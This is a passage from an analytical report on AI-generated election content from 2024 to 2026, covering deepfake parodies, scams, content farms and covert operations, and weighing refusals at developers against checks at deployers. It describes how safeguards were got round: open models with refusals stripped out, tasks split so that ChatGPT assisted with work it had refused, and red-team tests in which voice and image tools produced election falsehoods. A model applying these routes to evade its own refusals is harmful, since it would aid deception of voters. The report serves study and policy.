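Chris Kohls, who makes conservative videos under the name Mr Reagan, produced the best-known American parody of the campaign. He took the visuals of Harris's first campaign advertisement and replaced the soundtrack with a cloned voice that called her a "diversity hire" who knew nothing about running the country. He also mixed in real clips of her. Kohls said that the two-minute video took him about 12 hours and that he meant it to be funny, but he would not name the software, according to WKBW's *Man behind viral AI-generated Kamala Harris video tells Scripps News*. Two specialists confirmed that AI had generated much of the audio.

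Kohls labelled the video a parody on both YouTube and X. On 26 July 2024 Elon Musk, X's owner and a Trump supporter, shared it without the label, adding "This is amazing" and a laughing emoji. The post had over 123 million views within days, according to *Elon Musk shares video with AI-generated voice of Kamala Harris* (Swenson, 2024). Musk later said on his profile that the video was a joke. The video also helped prompt California laws on deceptive election media, which Kohls challenged in court.

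Experts disagreed about whether the ad fooled anyone. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, thought most people would not believe the voice was Harris's, but that her voice made the message more powerful anyway. Rob Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen was certain that most viewers would not assume it was a joke. According to ABC News' *A parody ad shared by Elon Musk clones Kamala Harris' voice*, Kohls argued that it was obviously a parody with or without a label. Neither expert cited a survey of viewers, and the view count does not show how many people were fooled.

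### When a joke becomes a deception

Most databases separate jokes from deceptions by the maker's intent. Tuquero (2024), in *‘Not the AI election’*, reports that researchers at Purdue University found satire to be the most common purpose in their database of political deepfakes, followed by harming someone's reputation and then entertainment.

Intent is a poor test on its own, because makers have reasons to call their work a joke. Sahid SK, an AI artist in India, told NPR that he took on memes because angry candidates were less likely to sue over them, according to WBHM's *How AI deepfakes polluted elections in 2024* (2024). This advantage applied whatever he or his customers intended. Content meant as a joke can also mislead. A 16-year-old girl with no party affiliation got more than 400,000 views for a parody of one of British prime minister Rishi Sunak's TikTok videos. She hoped people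 would see the fun but conceded that it could mislead them, according to Computing's *Young voters targeted with misleading election content on TikTok*.

A better test is whether an ordinary viewer who sees the item in a particular post would think it recorded a real event. The answer can differ between posts of the same file. The porch picture was satire on the account that made it, but became deceptive with the caption about the motorcade. Kohls's video was plainly a parody where he posted it. Musk's post lacked the clearest sign that the video was a joke, and although the absurd script was still a clue, some viewers were probably misled.

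This test also helps to assign responsibility. Kohls did what a careful satirist can do, and Musk removed the context. For the Swift pictures, the account that labelled its post satire bears less blame than whoever put Trump's name on the Uncle Sam poster. The British group has the weakest claim to have been joking, because its own members supplied the false witnesses. Even if they did it for fun, the joke depended on some people believing the clip. A 64-year-old who was planning to switch from the Conservatives to Labour told the BBC that he at first thought the Streeting clip could be real.

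A cartoonish soft fake or an insulting deep roast rarely raises this problem, because its look stays with the file when people share it, unlike a label or caption.

### Politicians' faces as bait

Fraudsters use fakes of politicians to make money. In one Facebook advertisement, Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, appeared to announce a plan to "pull British citizens out of the crisis". The fraudsters had altered footage of a speech about energy that he gave in Scotland. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Doctored footage and hijacked accounts* (2024) traced the advertisement to a scam campaign that ran on Facebook and Instagram between 2022 and early 2024 and used fakes of Starmer, Sunak and other politicians to promote high-return investments. In January 2024 the communications company Fenimore Harper reported more than 100 paid video advertisements impersonating Sunak. These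 advertisements had reached as many as 400,000 people in a month, according to Mishcon de Reya's *The impact of deepfakes on the UK general election* (2024).

A fraudster can profit from very few victims, whereas a propagandist needs to change many votes. Suppose, hypothetically, that 400,000 people see a fraudulent advertisement and one in 10,000 sends £5,000. The fraudster would take £200,000 from 40 victims, but 40 changed votes would almost never decide a national election. The fraudster can also ignore the people who laugh at the video, whereas a party would worry about offending them.

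The same scam campaign used the rivals Starmer and Sunak because either man's authority could make an investment look safe. Elections also matter less to fraudsters, and the campaign had begun two years before the vote. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a more sophisticated video could make a scam more convincing, while political misinformation mostly works on people who already agree with it and can be crude. They therefore treat the four scams in the *WIRED* list as a separate problem, which platforms already tackle by finding and removing networks of scammers.

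Some scams look like political attacks. *Nigel Farage addresses 'bizarre AI videos' as pressure mounts on Elon Musk* (McDonald, 2026) describes advertisements for investment schemes that ran on X in June 2026 and showed Farage brawling with the governor of the Bank of England on a television set. Someone who saw only the fight might have suspected a political enemy, but the link in the advertisement is better evidence of the maker's purpose.

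Content farms make money from attention, usually through advertising or platforms' payments for popular posts. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found eleven accounts that had published more than 100 Facebook posts, mostly combining AI images with invented stories about politicians, especially Farage. The posts collected over 380,000 reactions. PoliticsHome describes a much larger set of channels that had produced over 56,000 videos and drew almost 1.2 billion views in 2025. Experts told PoliticsHome that the main risk had changed since 2024 from a single viral deepfake to mass-produced synthetic content.

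A content farm's posts may not reflect its owner's politics. A Dutch study available on ccinfo.nl examined hundreds of political Facebook pages and found that a small number of operators ran them for revenue rather than ideology. Of the pages whose location the researchers could establish, 85% had managers wholly or partly abroad, mainly in Vietnam. Reactions to posts with a right-wing slant were 78% supportive and 4% critical, while reactions to the rare left-wing posts were only 15% supportive. An operator in Vietnam with no interest in Dutch politics would therefore have good commercial reasons to post against immigration.

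A database could easily misattribute a page run by Vietnamese managers to a Dutch enthusiast. If investigators found the managers, the database might classify the page as foreign, even with no government behind it.

### The Dutch page run by members of parliament

Another Dutch Facebook page, "We are not filing charges against Geert Wilders", shows the opposite mistake. It looked like the work of fans of Wilders, who leads the far-right PVV, and it posted AI images against immigrants and the party's opponents. On 24 July 2025 it published a picture of Frans Timmermans, leader of the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA, in handcuffs between two policemen. The replies included at least ten death threats, according to DutchNews' *GroenLinks-PvdA reports PVV MPs over Timmermans AI threats* (2025).

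Days before the election of 29 October 2025, the newspaper de Volkskrant reported that two PVV members of parliament standing for re-election, Maikel Boon and Patrick Crijns, had secretly managed the page. Neither answered the newspaper's questions, and the page disappeared soon after the newspaper approached them. AFP's *Wilders sorry for AI-generated attacks on rival* (2025) reports that Wilders apologised to Timmermans. He kept both men on the party's list. GroenLinks-PvdA filed a criminal complaint. Bart Schermer, a law professor quoted in Leiden University's *Spreading fake AI-generated images of Frans Timmermans is slander* (2025), said that publishing the arrest picture was slander, and that the page's managers were more likely to be liable for the threats if they had seen them and left them up.

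EUobserver reported that the page had 74 million views between June and October 2025, about 500,000 a day. DutchNews reported the same daily figure as unique visitors, but if it counts views, the number of people may have been much lower.

The evidence that the two men ran the page is strong. Wilders's apology supports it, because a party leader would be expected to dispute a false report two days before an election. The evidence that they made the pictures is weaker. DutchReview's *Two right-wing PVV MPs caught creating fake AI images of opposition leader* says in its headline that they did, but it describes de Volkskrant's finding as being about who ran the page. An assistant or a follower could have generated the images. Under the definition used here, the content still belongs to the candidates because they published it on a page they controlled, even if the party never ordered it.

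Anyone classifying the page by its appearance would have attributed it to supporters, but journalists suspected otherwise. A user's note preserved in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024) quotes the magazine De Groene Amsterdammer as concluding, by December 2024, that Boon was "most likely" behind a set of such pages. Two MPs' names became national news about ten months later.

### How many hobbyists in the 2024 record were party staff

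One case from 2025 does not show how often this happened in 2024. The page also drew unusual scrutiny because of its size, and a party worker with a few thousand followers would probably have gone unnoticed.

Even if party staff were secretly behind all of the ten or so incidents that the IPIE's count leaves for supporters, satirists and fraudsters, the share for candidates and parties would rise only from 25% to about 30%. The 99 incidents of unknown origin could include many more by party staff. The *WIRED* analysis can't be used for a similar estimate because Kapoor and Narayanan counted campaigning by candidates and by supporters together.

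Some of these creators are more likely than others to have had a hidden client. Kohls and Kaye are public figures who put their names to their work, and the artist behind the Biden poster gave NBC an account that it could check. All three could have hidden a payment, but nothing suggests that they did. The British group's independence is less certain because its members stayed anonymous, though it targeted both Labour's leadership and Farage, which fits no obvious party client. Anonymous accounts that constantly praise one party, as the Dutch page did, deserve the most suspicion.

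A post's slant is weak evidence of a link to a party, and so is a share by the party's leader. Wilders reused material from a page that his own MPs ran, but Trump shared a picture that a Democrat had made for Biden.

Facebook's record of who manages a page, or a recovery phone number that belongs to a party employee, would be much better evidence. Campaign photographs that appear on a fan page before their official release would also point to an insider, though a leak could explain a single instance. Payments are the most useful evidence because they can show a party's role even when its staff never use the account. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported that Advance UK, a small party to the right of Reform, had funded an apparently independent AI-generated rapper.

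## Which tools were used, and the case for safeguards at developers

Payment and login records can connect an item to a party, but they seldom show which software produced it. The software matters for policy because a developer can build safeguards only into its own models. A few companies could have turned away most makers in 2024 if those makers used the companies' commercial models, but not if they ran freely available software on their own computers.

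### How the tools became known

In most cases the maker of the content named the tool. Officials of Golkar in Indonesia and PTI in Pakistan, as well as the consultant Yose Rizal, said what they had used. OpenAI found the Iranian articles and STOIC's comments in its own records. In a few cases outsiders identified the tool.

The Biden robocall is the best test of whether a tool can be identified from its output. Pindrop, a voice-security company, concluded from the audio that Eleven Labs' software had produced it. Traces of synthesis were strong in phrases Biden was unlikely to have said, such as the instruction to "press two now", and weak in "What a bunch of malarkey". Six days after the calls, Fortune's *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024) reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that Eleven Labs had traced the audio to its creator and suspended the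 account. Almost a month later the magician who made the recordings, Paul Carpenter, confirmed Pindrop's finding by showing NBC News how he had made them with Eleven Labs. He said they took about 20 minutes, according to Engadget's *FCC fines political consultant $6 million for deepfake robocalls*.

Chris Kohls never named the software behind his parody of Kamala Harris, so the evidence about which tool he used is thinner. Gupta (2024), in *VP Harris Deepfake Raises Election Integrity Questions*, reports that Pindrop, where he is chief technology officer, split the soundtrack into four-second segments and classed fifteen as synthetic and six as real. Pindrop then compared the synthetic voice with the traces left by more than 350 AI systems and matched it to TorToise, an open-source voice model that anyone can download. Gupta could not tell whether Kohls had run TorToise himself or used a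 website built on it, though one site that offered a Harris-like voice seemed to use it. Pindrop sells this kind of analysis, and nobody has confirmed the match.

Some AI-generated articles include evidence of which tool wrote them. DC Weekly, the fake American newspaper connected with John Mark Dougan, switched to AI on 20 September 2023. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) compared the site's output before and after the switch and found that one article from the first day included a sentence attributing it to OpenAI's GPT-3. This is good evidence but not conclusive, because language models often misstate their own version and other companies' models sometimes wrongly name OpenAI as their developer.

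The table lists the main cases in which the tool is public. "Hosted" means a company runs the model on its own computers and people use it over the internet.

| Maker and content | Tool | Hosted or open-weight | How the tool became known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Carpenter, for Steve Kramer: Biden robocall | Eleven Labs | Hosted | Carpenter's account; audio analysis by Pindrop |
| PTI: Imran Khan's speech from prison | Eleven Labs | Hosted | The party's account |
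| Golkar: Suharto video | Midjourney, Leonardo AI, Eleven Labs and the party's own technology | Mostly hosted | A party official, to Reuters |
| Two commissioned artists: pictures of Prabowo | Midjourney | Hosted | The artists, to Reuters |
| Yose Rizal's Pemilu.AI: candidates' speeches and slogans | OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | Hosted | Rizal, to Reuters |
| Divyendra Jadoun: trial phone conversations | A Mistral language model | Not stated | Jadoun's account |
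| Chris Kohls: Harris parody | TorToise | Open-source model, possibly through a website | Audio analysis, reported by Gupta |
| DC Weekly, from September 2023: rewritten news | Probably OpenAI's GPT-3 | Hosted | Text left in an article |
| Dougan's network, from summer 2024: rewritten news | Probably an altered version of Meta's Llama 3 | Open-weight | Leaked documents, the U.S. Treasury and inference by Recorded Future |
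| Iranian operation: articles and comments on the US election | OpenAI's models | Hosted | OpenAI's records |
| STOIC: articles and comments, some about India | OpenAI's models | Hosted | OpenAI's records |

Eight of the eleven rows involve hosted services, and OpenAI or ElevenLabs appears in seven. These counts overstate how much makers relied on hosted services, because companies can find only the use of their own systems. Campaigns that are proud of their videos also talk about their tools more readily than forgers do, and they have little reason to avoid commercial services.

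The tool is probably unknown in well over half of the recorded cases, though nobody can give an exact figure. Kapoor and Narayanan coded the *WIRED* list for purpose, deception and cost but not for the tool, and the German Marshall Fund's map has no field for it. The tool is usually unknown when the maker is, which would be true of most of the 46% of IPIE incidents without a source. Many known makers, such as most of the French parties in 2024, never said what software they used. The cases where the tool is unknown include the Slovak recording, the boycott call in Imran Khan's voice and the Wes Streeting clip.

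### The argument for safeguards at the developer

Developers can train a language model to refuse certain kinds of request by rewarding it for declining them. Image and voice tools often rely on a separate filter that checks the instruction or the result before the user receives anything.

A developer can also decline to release a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it. This helps keep the refusals in place, because anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filter or retrain it until it stops refusing. Account bans, identity checks and labels are separate measures taken by the company that offers the product.

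The case for relying on developers has three premises:

1. The makers relied on models whose developers could refuse.
2. Refusal would have prevented the content or made it dearer.
3. Refusal can spare legitimate campaign use.

If either of the first two is false, refusals achieve little. If the third is false, they may work but do more harm than good.

### Whether the makers relied on models that could refuse

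The parties and consultants in the table mostly relied on hosted models, and so did some deceivers. Carpenter used a commercial website. DC Weekly's operators apparently used an American company's model for months, and it produced what they asked for. Notes from the model's output remained in some articles and show that the operators wanted text that "favors Republicans and Trump" and was cynical about the American government.

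Dougan's network then moved to its own server. It isn't clear that refusals caused the network's trouble with Western AI systems, and the U.S. Treasury says it moved for a different reason, to avoid the risk that foreign hosting companies would block its work. But the move shows that a state-funded operation could do without a hosted model.

Recorded Future thinks the server probably ran a version of Llama 3 that other people had altered to stop it refusing requests. Dougan had mentioned an "uncensored" Llama model at the Moscow round table in January 2025. One article also had a January 2023 knowledge cutoff left in its text, close to the March 2023 cutoff of the most likely candidate. The candidates are small models, far less capable than the best of their time, so a rule against publicly releasing only the most powerful models would not have affected them.

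The GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, helped the network pay for the switch. Recorded Future says that removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions, and blames this for the stray model text in the network's articles. But DC Weekly's articles contained the same kind of stray text when the site used a hosted model, so the switch may not be the cause. The network kept growing after the switch, and Recorded Future counted more than 300 new websites in roughly the first nine months of 2025.

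Smaller makers also had alternatives. Technologists in India told Daepp and colleagues that they got round models' built-in limits by running open models themselves. They also produced software that people with less skill could use. Websites that offer celebrity voices similarly require no technical knowledge from visitors, even if the underlying model is open. In that case, the website's owner could refuse a request but the model's developer could not.

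Withholding weights has a mixed record as a remedy. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that OpenAI held back its most capable GPT-2 models in 2019 partly because it feared misinformation, and that Meta's release of the first LLaMA in 2023 caused similar alarm. By the end of 2024 they had seen no evidence of large-scale voter persuasion with such models. The Russian server shows that a developer that publishes weights can't control who uses them, but it doesn't contradict Kapoor and Narayanan, because using a model for propaganda is not the same as persuading many people with it. Withholding the weights would have helped only if other developers of adequate models had done the same.

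So the first premise holds for most of the parties and hobbyists whose tools are public and for some of the deceivers, but not for the people with the most skill or money, who include the makers that governments worry about most.

### What the content would have cost without AI

Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what each of the 39 deceptive items in the *WIRED* list would have cost to make without AI, for example by hiring a video editor, a voice actor or someone skilled in Photoshop. No estimate was more than a few hundred dollars. At $300 each, all 39 would have cost less than $12,000, a trivial sum for a national party or a foreign state.

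Their examples of content that could have been made without AI are persuasive. A voice impersonator could have recorded the Biden message, which was the same in every call. Trump's supporters could have handed out "Swifties for Trump" T-shirts at a rally and photographed people wearing them. Kramer's AI recording cost $150. If the AI tool had blocked the request and he had hired an impersonator instead, he might have paid a little more or less.

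The estimate relies on two researchers' judgement rather than price quotes from actors and editors. It also leaves out speed and secrecy. Carpenter returned two versions of the recording 76 minutes after Kramer emailed the script, according to the times in the FCC's order, and few impersonators would be as quick. Hiring anyone also creates a witness, as happened when Kramer hired Carpenter. A forger who runs the voice tool alone avoids that risk. Impersonators of Biden are also easier to find than impersonators of a Slovak opposition leader.

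A few hundred dollars matters more to hobbyists than to parties or states, so refusals by AI tools would prevent more content from hobbyists. Much of what hobbyists make is satire. The 16-year-old who parodied Rishi Sunak on TikTok, for example, would hardly have paid an editor $300, so she probably wouldn't have made the video if her tool had refused.

### The reply that AI's advantage is volume

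Daepp and colleagues accept that forgers could often get realistic fakes without AI, but they see AI's advantage in helping operators avoid detection and work in more languages and formats. The estimate of a few hundred dollars is for a single item in one language, so it does not account for these advantages. The content farms that PoliticsHome described had made over 56,000 videos, which would have cost $5.6 million to make by hand at a hypothetical $100 each.

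Dougan's network shows how large the gain in volume can be, although comparing it with an earlier operation exaggerates the gain. The network published over 19,000 articles a month in the spring of 2024, according to Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets*. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that, before generative AI, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian operation that targeted the 2016 American election, employed about 400 people to produce almost 1,000 pieces a week. At that rate, Dougan's network would have needed some 1,750 people.

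But the agency's staff invented characters, drew memes and ran Facebook groups, while the network rewrote other people's news. Fake newspapers used to be filled by copying and pasting, which also takes little work. DC Weekly did this until September 2023, mostly with articles from the right-wing site Gateway Pundit and the Russian broadcaster RT. Wack and colleagues found that after switching to AI, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier months before. That increase is large, but far smaller than the difference between a handful of people and 1,750.

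AI may have helped the network more by disguising copied articles than by increasing their number. A search for a sentence from one of the older articles would have found the original, but a search for the AI versions found nothing. The network also used AI to help choose stories by scoring articles for importance. By mid-2024 it had more than 1,000 profiles of invented journalists on 120 new websites, according to Recorded Future (2024).

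Wack and colleagues base their finding that the site covered a wider range of subjects partly on a rise in topic diversity from 0.29 to 0.45. But the measure averages how many topics each article mixes, which can differ from how many subjects the site covered. The change in sources is clearer evidence, because the site began translating Russian state media and rewriting mainstream American news.

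Help with languages is a more distinctive benefit of AI. Ritwick Shrivastav, the Indian consultant, told Daepp and colleagues that his local staff used ChatGPT to send him reports in English, which let him work in any part of the country. Defenders in Taiwan used to recognise Chinese operations by mistakes in converting the mainland's simplified characters to the traditional ones used in Taiwan, and AI makes such mistakes easier to avoid. Recorded Future found Dougan's network publishing in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili for the first time in 2025. The Diplomat describes a smear video that drew hundreds of apparently AI-written comments in English and Urdu.

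Varying the wording of a message can also help an operator. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* compares AI rewording with the older tactic of posting one message many times, which relies on people's tendency to believe claims they have heard before. Daepp and colleagues cite experiments in which people were significantly more likely to mistake reworded posts than identical ones for a real consensus.

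Felix Simon and Sacha Altay give the main response to these arguments in *Don't Panic Yet*. They argue that attention is the bottleneck, because people have limited time and the internet already holds more falsehoods than anyone reads. People who want misinformation look for it and find it, so a larger supply changes little. They also note that repetition stops persuading people who distrust the source. They allow one exception, for subjects with little other information available.

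The Russian sites fit their argument fairly well, since few of those aimed at Americans in 2025 had drawn any notice on social media. But the sites existed to make a few invented stories look credible, so they could still be useful to their operators with few readers. The reply about volume is right that AI makes some propaganda much cheaper, but that doesn't show that the extra material changed many votes.

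Developers would have trouble blocking this material through refusals. A request to rewrite a news article in a more critical tone could come from a Russian operator, a student or a partisan blogger. Twenty versions of a comment about a bus plan could be for a fake campaign or a marketing department. The deception comes from publishing the article in a fake newspaper or the comments under twenty false names, which the developer does not see. A forged confession by a named politician is much easier to recognise and refuse, but it also costs little to make without AI. The second premise is therefore weakest for the content that developers could most easily refuse.

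### Evidence that limits changed what people made

Image generators provide some evidence that refusals work on unskilled users. During a recent border conflict in India, the AI images that people shared showed at most cartoon blood, which Daepp and colleagues consider consistent with the generators' rules against violent images. This evidence is only suggestive. It comes from outside an election, and some makers may have preferred a cartoonish style, as Shrivastav did when he wanted viewers to know that a picture was AI-made. A better test would compare pictures from tools with and without such rules.

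Midjourney's restrictions affected how artists made the Prabowo pictures more than what they produced. Lusi Yulistia, one of the commissioned artists, told Reuters that the tool "has limitations regarding political content" and that she used it only to restyle an original photograph, but she still delivered campaign art. Five artists said that Indonesian campaigns had hired creators who used Midjourney, Leonardo AI, Microsoft's Bing or Pika Labs, so an artist could try another tool if one refused a request.

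Refusals can also fail because a large operation makes many separate requests. ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against Japan's prime minister, but it edited the same person's status reports on a much wider effort.

### Whether refusals can spare legitimate campaigns

Kapoor and Narayanan judged most of the campaign uses in the *WIRED* list to be honest. A developer that refused every political request would have blocked those uses too. OpenAI's rules of 10 January 2024 came close to such a refusal. According to Reuters, they prohibited using its technology for campaigning or lobbying, and creating images of real people, including politicians. That month, in its first action under the rules, OpenAI banned the developer of a chatbot for Dean Phillips. Google prohibited using its Bard chatbot for misinformation, but not for campaigning.

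The Indonesian campaigns show how such a broad rule worked in practice. Rizal argued that his OpenAI-based app supported candidates' decisions rather than creating campaigns. Anies Baswedan's policy chatbot complied with OpenAI's rules only if they are read very generously, but few people would call it harmful. With a stricter model, voters would not have had the chatbot, though a rival could have offered the same service using an open-weight model.

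Voice cloning is the hardest case because the authorised and forged versions can be almost identical. Imran Khan's party cloned his voice for a speech that he had approved, and somebody else cloned it to announce a false boycott. A developer that refused to clone Khan's voice would have stopped his party from campaigning with it while he was in prison, but one that allowed it would also have helped the forger, if the forger used that tool. The developer can't tell from the request whether Khan agreed.

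A developer could ask for proof of the speaker's consent. Gupta reports that some commercial vendors are considering systems for checking consent, which developers of open-source models would struggle to enforce. The simplest check has the speaker read a sentence aloud. Khan, who was in jail, and Suharto, who was dead, could not have passed it. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a Californian candidate with laryngitis who openly used a clone of his voice to talk to voters. He would also have failed the check unless he had recorded the sentence before he fell ill. In such cases, someone would have to examine documents or speak to a lawyer, and a company that deals with the customer is better placed to do that than one that only trains the model.

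Narrow refusals are easier to defend. Few campaigns have a legitimate reason to ask for a leaflet with the wrong polling date or a fake secret recording of a rival admitting to bribery. But even a narrow rule against cloning a candidate without consent would have blocked Kohls's labelled parody. A text filter would also have missed some of the worst content. Kramer's script gave the correct voting day and urged Democrats to save their votes for November, which a sincere but confused activist might have written. The main deception was the president's voice, so only a limit on voice cloning would have worked.

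The third premise therefore holds for a short list of flagrant requests, but not for broad bans on political content or for any voice clone where the developer cannot find out whether the speaker agreed.

### What has changed since 2024

By late 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were only some months behind the best hosted ones. Anyone with suitable computers can therefore run a language model more capable than any used to make the 2024 content. This seriously weakens the first premise where text is concerned. Even if every American developer withheld its weights, the Chinese models would still be available. Dougan's network probably used a small model, which suggests that propagandists don't need the best one.

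Better and cheaper video tools strengthen the second premise, at least for makers who want many videos. Microsoft counted more than 1,000 AI-made videos from the Russian operation Storm-1516 in early 2026. Staging them at $300 each would have cost over $300,000, so AI saves much more on a series of videos than on a single fake. It is not clear which tools the operators used. If they ran the software themselves, refusals by developers could not have raised their costs.

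Refusals may have more effect on the new firms C. Shawn Eib described to Axios, which sell influence services. A small firm without engineers is more likely than a military intelligence service to depend on a hosted product. That will hold only until someone sells these firms an easy-to-use product built on an open model, as websites already do with cloned voices.

The third premise is harder to satisfy now than in 2024 because ordinary campaigns use AI much more, so a broad refusal would block more legitimate work. Some AI-made ads in the 2026 American midterms also show opponents saying things they never said, under the name of the candidate who paid for the ad. A developer that refused to make these ads would be deciding what a Senate candidate may broadcast, and many people who dislike the ads would dislike that too. Newer models may be better at judging what a request is for, but they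 still cannot determine from the request alone whether the person portrayed has agreed.

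## The case for safeguards at deployers

A company that offers an AI tool to the public can question its customers. Suppose the sound engineer in the earlier example orders a clone of the mayor's voice from the start-up's website. The start-up can ask who she is, charge her card and demand proof that the mayor agreed. It can forbid political work, monitor what her account produces and mark the audio as artificial. If the police come later, it can give them her name. A laboratory that published a voice model for anyone to download can't do any of these things.

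Many companies, including OpenAI and ElevenLabs, both develop and deploy models. Others build on someone else's model. Yose Rizal's Pemilu.AI, for example, ran on OpenAI's models. Rizal's firm was the deployer and knew the Indonesian candidates, while OpenAI knew at most that it had a software customer.

The case for relying on deployers holds only if makers used accounts that a company could tie to a person, and the company can tell authorised use from impersonation and enforces its own rules.

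### Accounts that lead to a person

Most of the makers whose tools are publicly known used hosted services, which normally require an account. An account opened with a throwaway email address doesn't identify its owner, but a payment card usually leads to a bank that has checked the cardholder's identity.

Daepp and colleagues report that Indian fact-checkers saw use of ElevenLabs for voice clones drop when the company introduced a fee of $1 a month. Since hardly anyone would give up a useful tool to save a dollar, Daepp and colleagues attribute the drop to the payment details, which tied users to identified accounts.

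This evidence is thin because it comes from interviews, with no usage data or dates. Fact-checkers see the clips that people send them, not the company's sign-ups, and they often have to guess which tool produced a clip. The drop may have happened because people moved to a free rival, or because a busy period for fakes ended. Even if the fee caused it, fear of identification is only one explanation. Entering card details is a nuisance, and some people have no card that a foreign company accepts. Those obstacles would put off honest hobbyists as readily as forgers. ElevenLabs could settle much of this by publishing how many accounts cloned voices before and after the fee, and how many of them broke its rules.

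Still, the explanation fits what Indian creators said about their fear of defamation cases. It also fits research, cited by Daepp and colleagues, showing that people who make sexual deepfakes worry about legal consequences. The fee probably had some deterrent effect, but nobody knows how large.

Identifying users deters only those who expect to be investigated. ElevenLabs could trace the account Paul Carpenter used to make the Biden recording, but the account led to him, not to Steve Kramer. A state agency can also pay with cards in other people's names.

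Keeping such records is also risky. Daepp and colleagues warn that governments could abuse user verification to suppress speech, and want strict limits on who can see the data. The Pakistani police, for example, would have wanted a file that linked PTI staff by name to Imran Khan's cloned speech.

### Telling a campaign from an impostor

ElevenLabs' *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026) describes two checks on voice cloning. No Go Voices screens uploaded samples and is designed to block clones of public officials, candidates and celebrities. Voice CAPTCHA has the user read a newly generated script aloud and compares the reading with the uploaded sample.

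The live reading would have correctly separated authorized from unauthorized cloning in some of the Indian cases. Shakti Singh Rathore, who recorded his own samples, could have read a script, but whoever cloned Narendra Modi's voice to endorse a local candidate could not have had Modi read one.

The list of blocked voices, by contrast, stops both impostors and the candidate's own staff, as a developer's refusal would. ElevenLabs' election page includes no exemption for politicians who consent, though the company may grant exemptions case by case.

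Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* suggests a compromise in which tools would require extra information from anyone who wanted to depict a current candidate, and campaigns that supplied it could go ahead. For Khan, a company might have accepted a letter from his lawyers. But someone would have to check each letter, in every country with an election and often within hours, and the letters could be forged.

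Outside testers found these checks weak in 2024. For *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tried to make six tools produce election falsehoods in politicians' voices, such as Emmanuel Macron admitting that he had misused campaign funds. The group reported an overall success rate of 80%. Speechify and PlayHT produced a convincing clone in all 40 of their test runs.

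Three other tools, Descript, Invideo AI and Veed, required the user to upload a specific statement before cloning a voice. If all six tools had 40 runs each, an overall failure rate of 80% means these three together failed at least 60% of the time, even if the remaining three, including ElevenLabs, failed every time. Requiring a statement therefore did not reliably confirm that the speaker had agreed.

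Of the six, only ElevenLabs recognised and blocked American and British politicians, but it did not block major politicians from the European Union. The testers also chose famous targets. A company would have had to think of adding a less famous politician to its block list, such as Michal Šimečka, the target of the Slovak recording. ElevenLabs now expands its list as election campaigns begin.

OpenAI avoided the problem of consent by refusing requests from everyone. OpenAI (2024) estimated that ChatGPT rejected over 250,000 requests for images of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, JD Vance, Joe Biden and Tim Walz in the month before the American election, or about 8,000 a day, which shows that the block was in operation.

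OpenAI's count of refused requests is poor evidence of how much deception the refusals prevented. A single user may account for twenty of them, and many people probably wanted a joke or a birthday card. OpenAI gave no estimate of how many requests got through, or of how many people went on to another generator. The same safeguard would have refused Harris's own staff as well as a forger, so the count is no evidence that a deployer can tell the two apart.

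### The rules at the time of the 2026 midterms

By 2026 OpenAI had replaced its near-total ban on campaign use with rules that distinguish helping a campaign's staff from producing its messages. The help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* allows internal memos, research summaries, and drafts of speeches that a person will deliver. It prohibits campaign emails, texts, robocalls and posts at scale, as well as chatbots that talk to voters. The rules apply to all users, including a candidate's supporters.

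Under these rules, Pemilu.AI could still draft a candidate's speech, but probably not the social media posts. The rules would forbid Anies Baswedan's policy chatbot. OpenAI does not specify how many messages count as "scaled", so a volunteer who writes fifteen posts about a school board race has to guess whether that is allowed.

The ban on campaigning in OpenAI's formal usage policy sounds broader than the company's election statement, as Bernard (2026) pointed out in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*. OpenAI's help page resolves the mismatch, at least in wording, by defining political campaigning as scaled messaging for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure.

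The table is based on Bernard's June 2026 comparison and, for OpenAI and ElevenLabs, the companies' own pages. SynthID and C2PA, two ways of marking AI output, are explained below.

| Company | Rules on political use | Marking and tracing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No scaled campaign messages, voter-facing campaign chatbots or political ads; internal work, translation and speech drafts allowed | SynthID and C2PA on images |
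| Anthropic | Similar bans on election misuse, and a ban on misinformation | Offers no image, video or audio generator |
| Google | Rules against deception in search, advertising and YouTube; its election page sets out no specific limits on what its generators may make | SynthID on its generative products |
| ElevenLabs | Blocks clones of officials and candidates | SynthID, and tracing of audio to the account |
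| Meta | Licence terms for its Llama models ban disinformation; its election statement leaves out its Meta AI assistant | Uses C2PA to identify AI posts |
| Microsoft | No update since the previous election cycle | Earlier commitments on C2PA |
| Perplexity | No use for political campaigns | Not covered |
| xAI | No clear election policy | Not covered |

These differences limit what the strictest company can achieve, because a forger needs only one permissive tool.

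### How well companies enforce their rules

Enforcement was patchy in 2024. OpenAI banned the developer of the Dean Phillips chatbot within weeks of publishing its rules against campaign use, but in its first review it did not find the use that Indonesian campaign staff described to Reuters. The obvious difference is that the Phillips bot was in the American news. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but a company that enforces its rules mainly after press coverage will miss campaigns in countries whose news its staff do not follow.

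Pemilu.AI also shows that knowing the customer is not enough to prevent campaign use. Rizal had no reason to turn candidates away, because they were his market. OpenAI prohibited campaign use but did not have his customer list.

Image tools did somewhat better than voice tools in the 2024 tests, though the tests differed too much for a close comparison. For *Fake Image Factories*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate gave Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus, DreamStudio and Microsoft's Image Creator 40 prompts each about the American presidential election. The tools produced election disinformation in 41% of the 160 tests.

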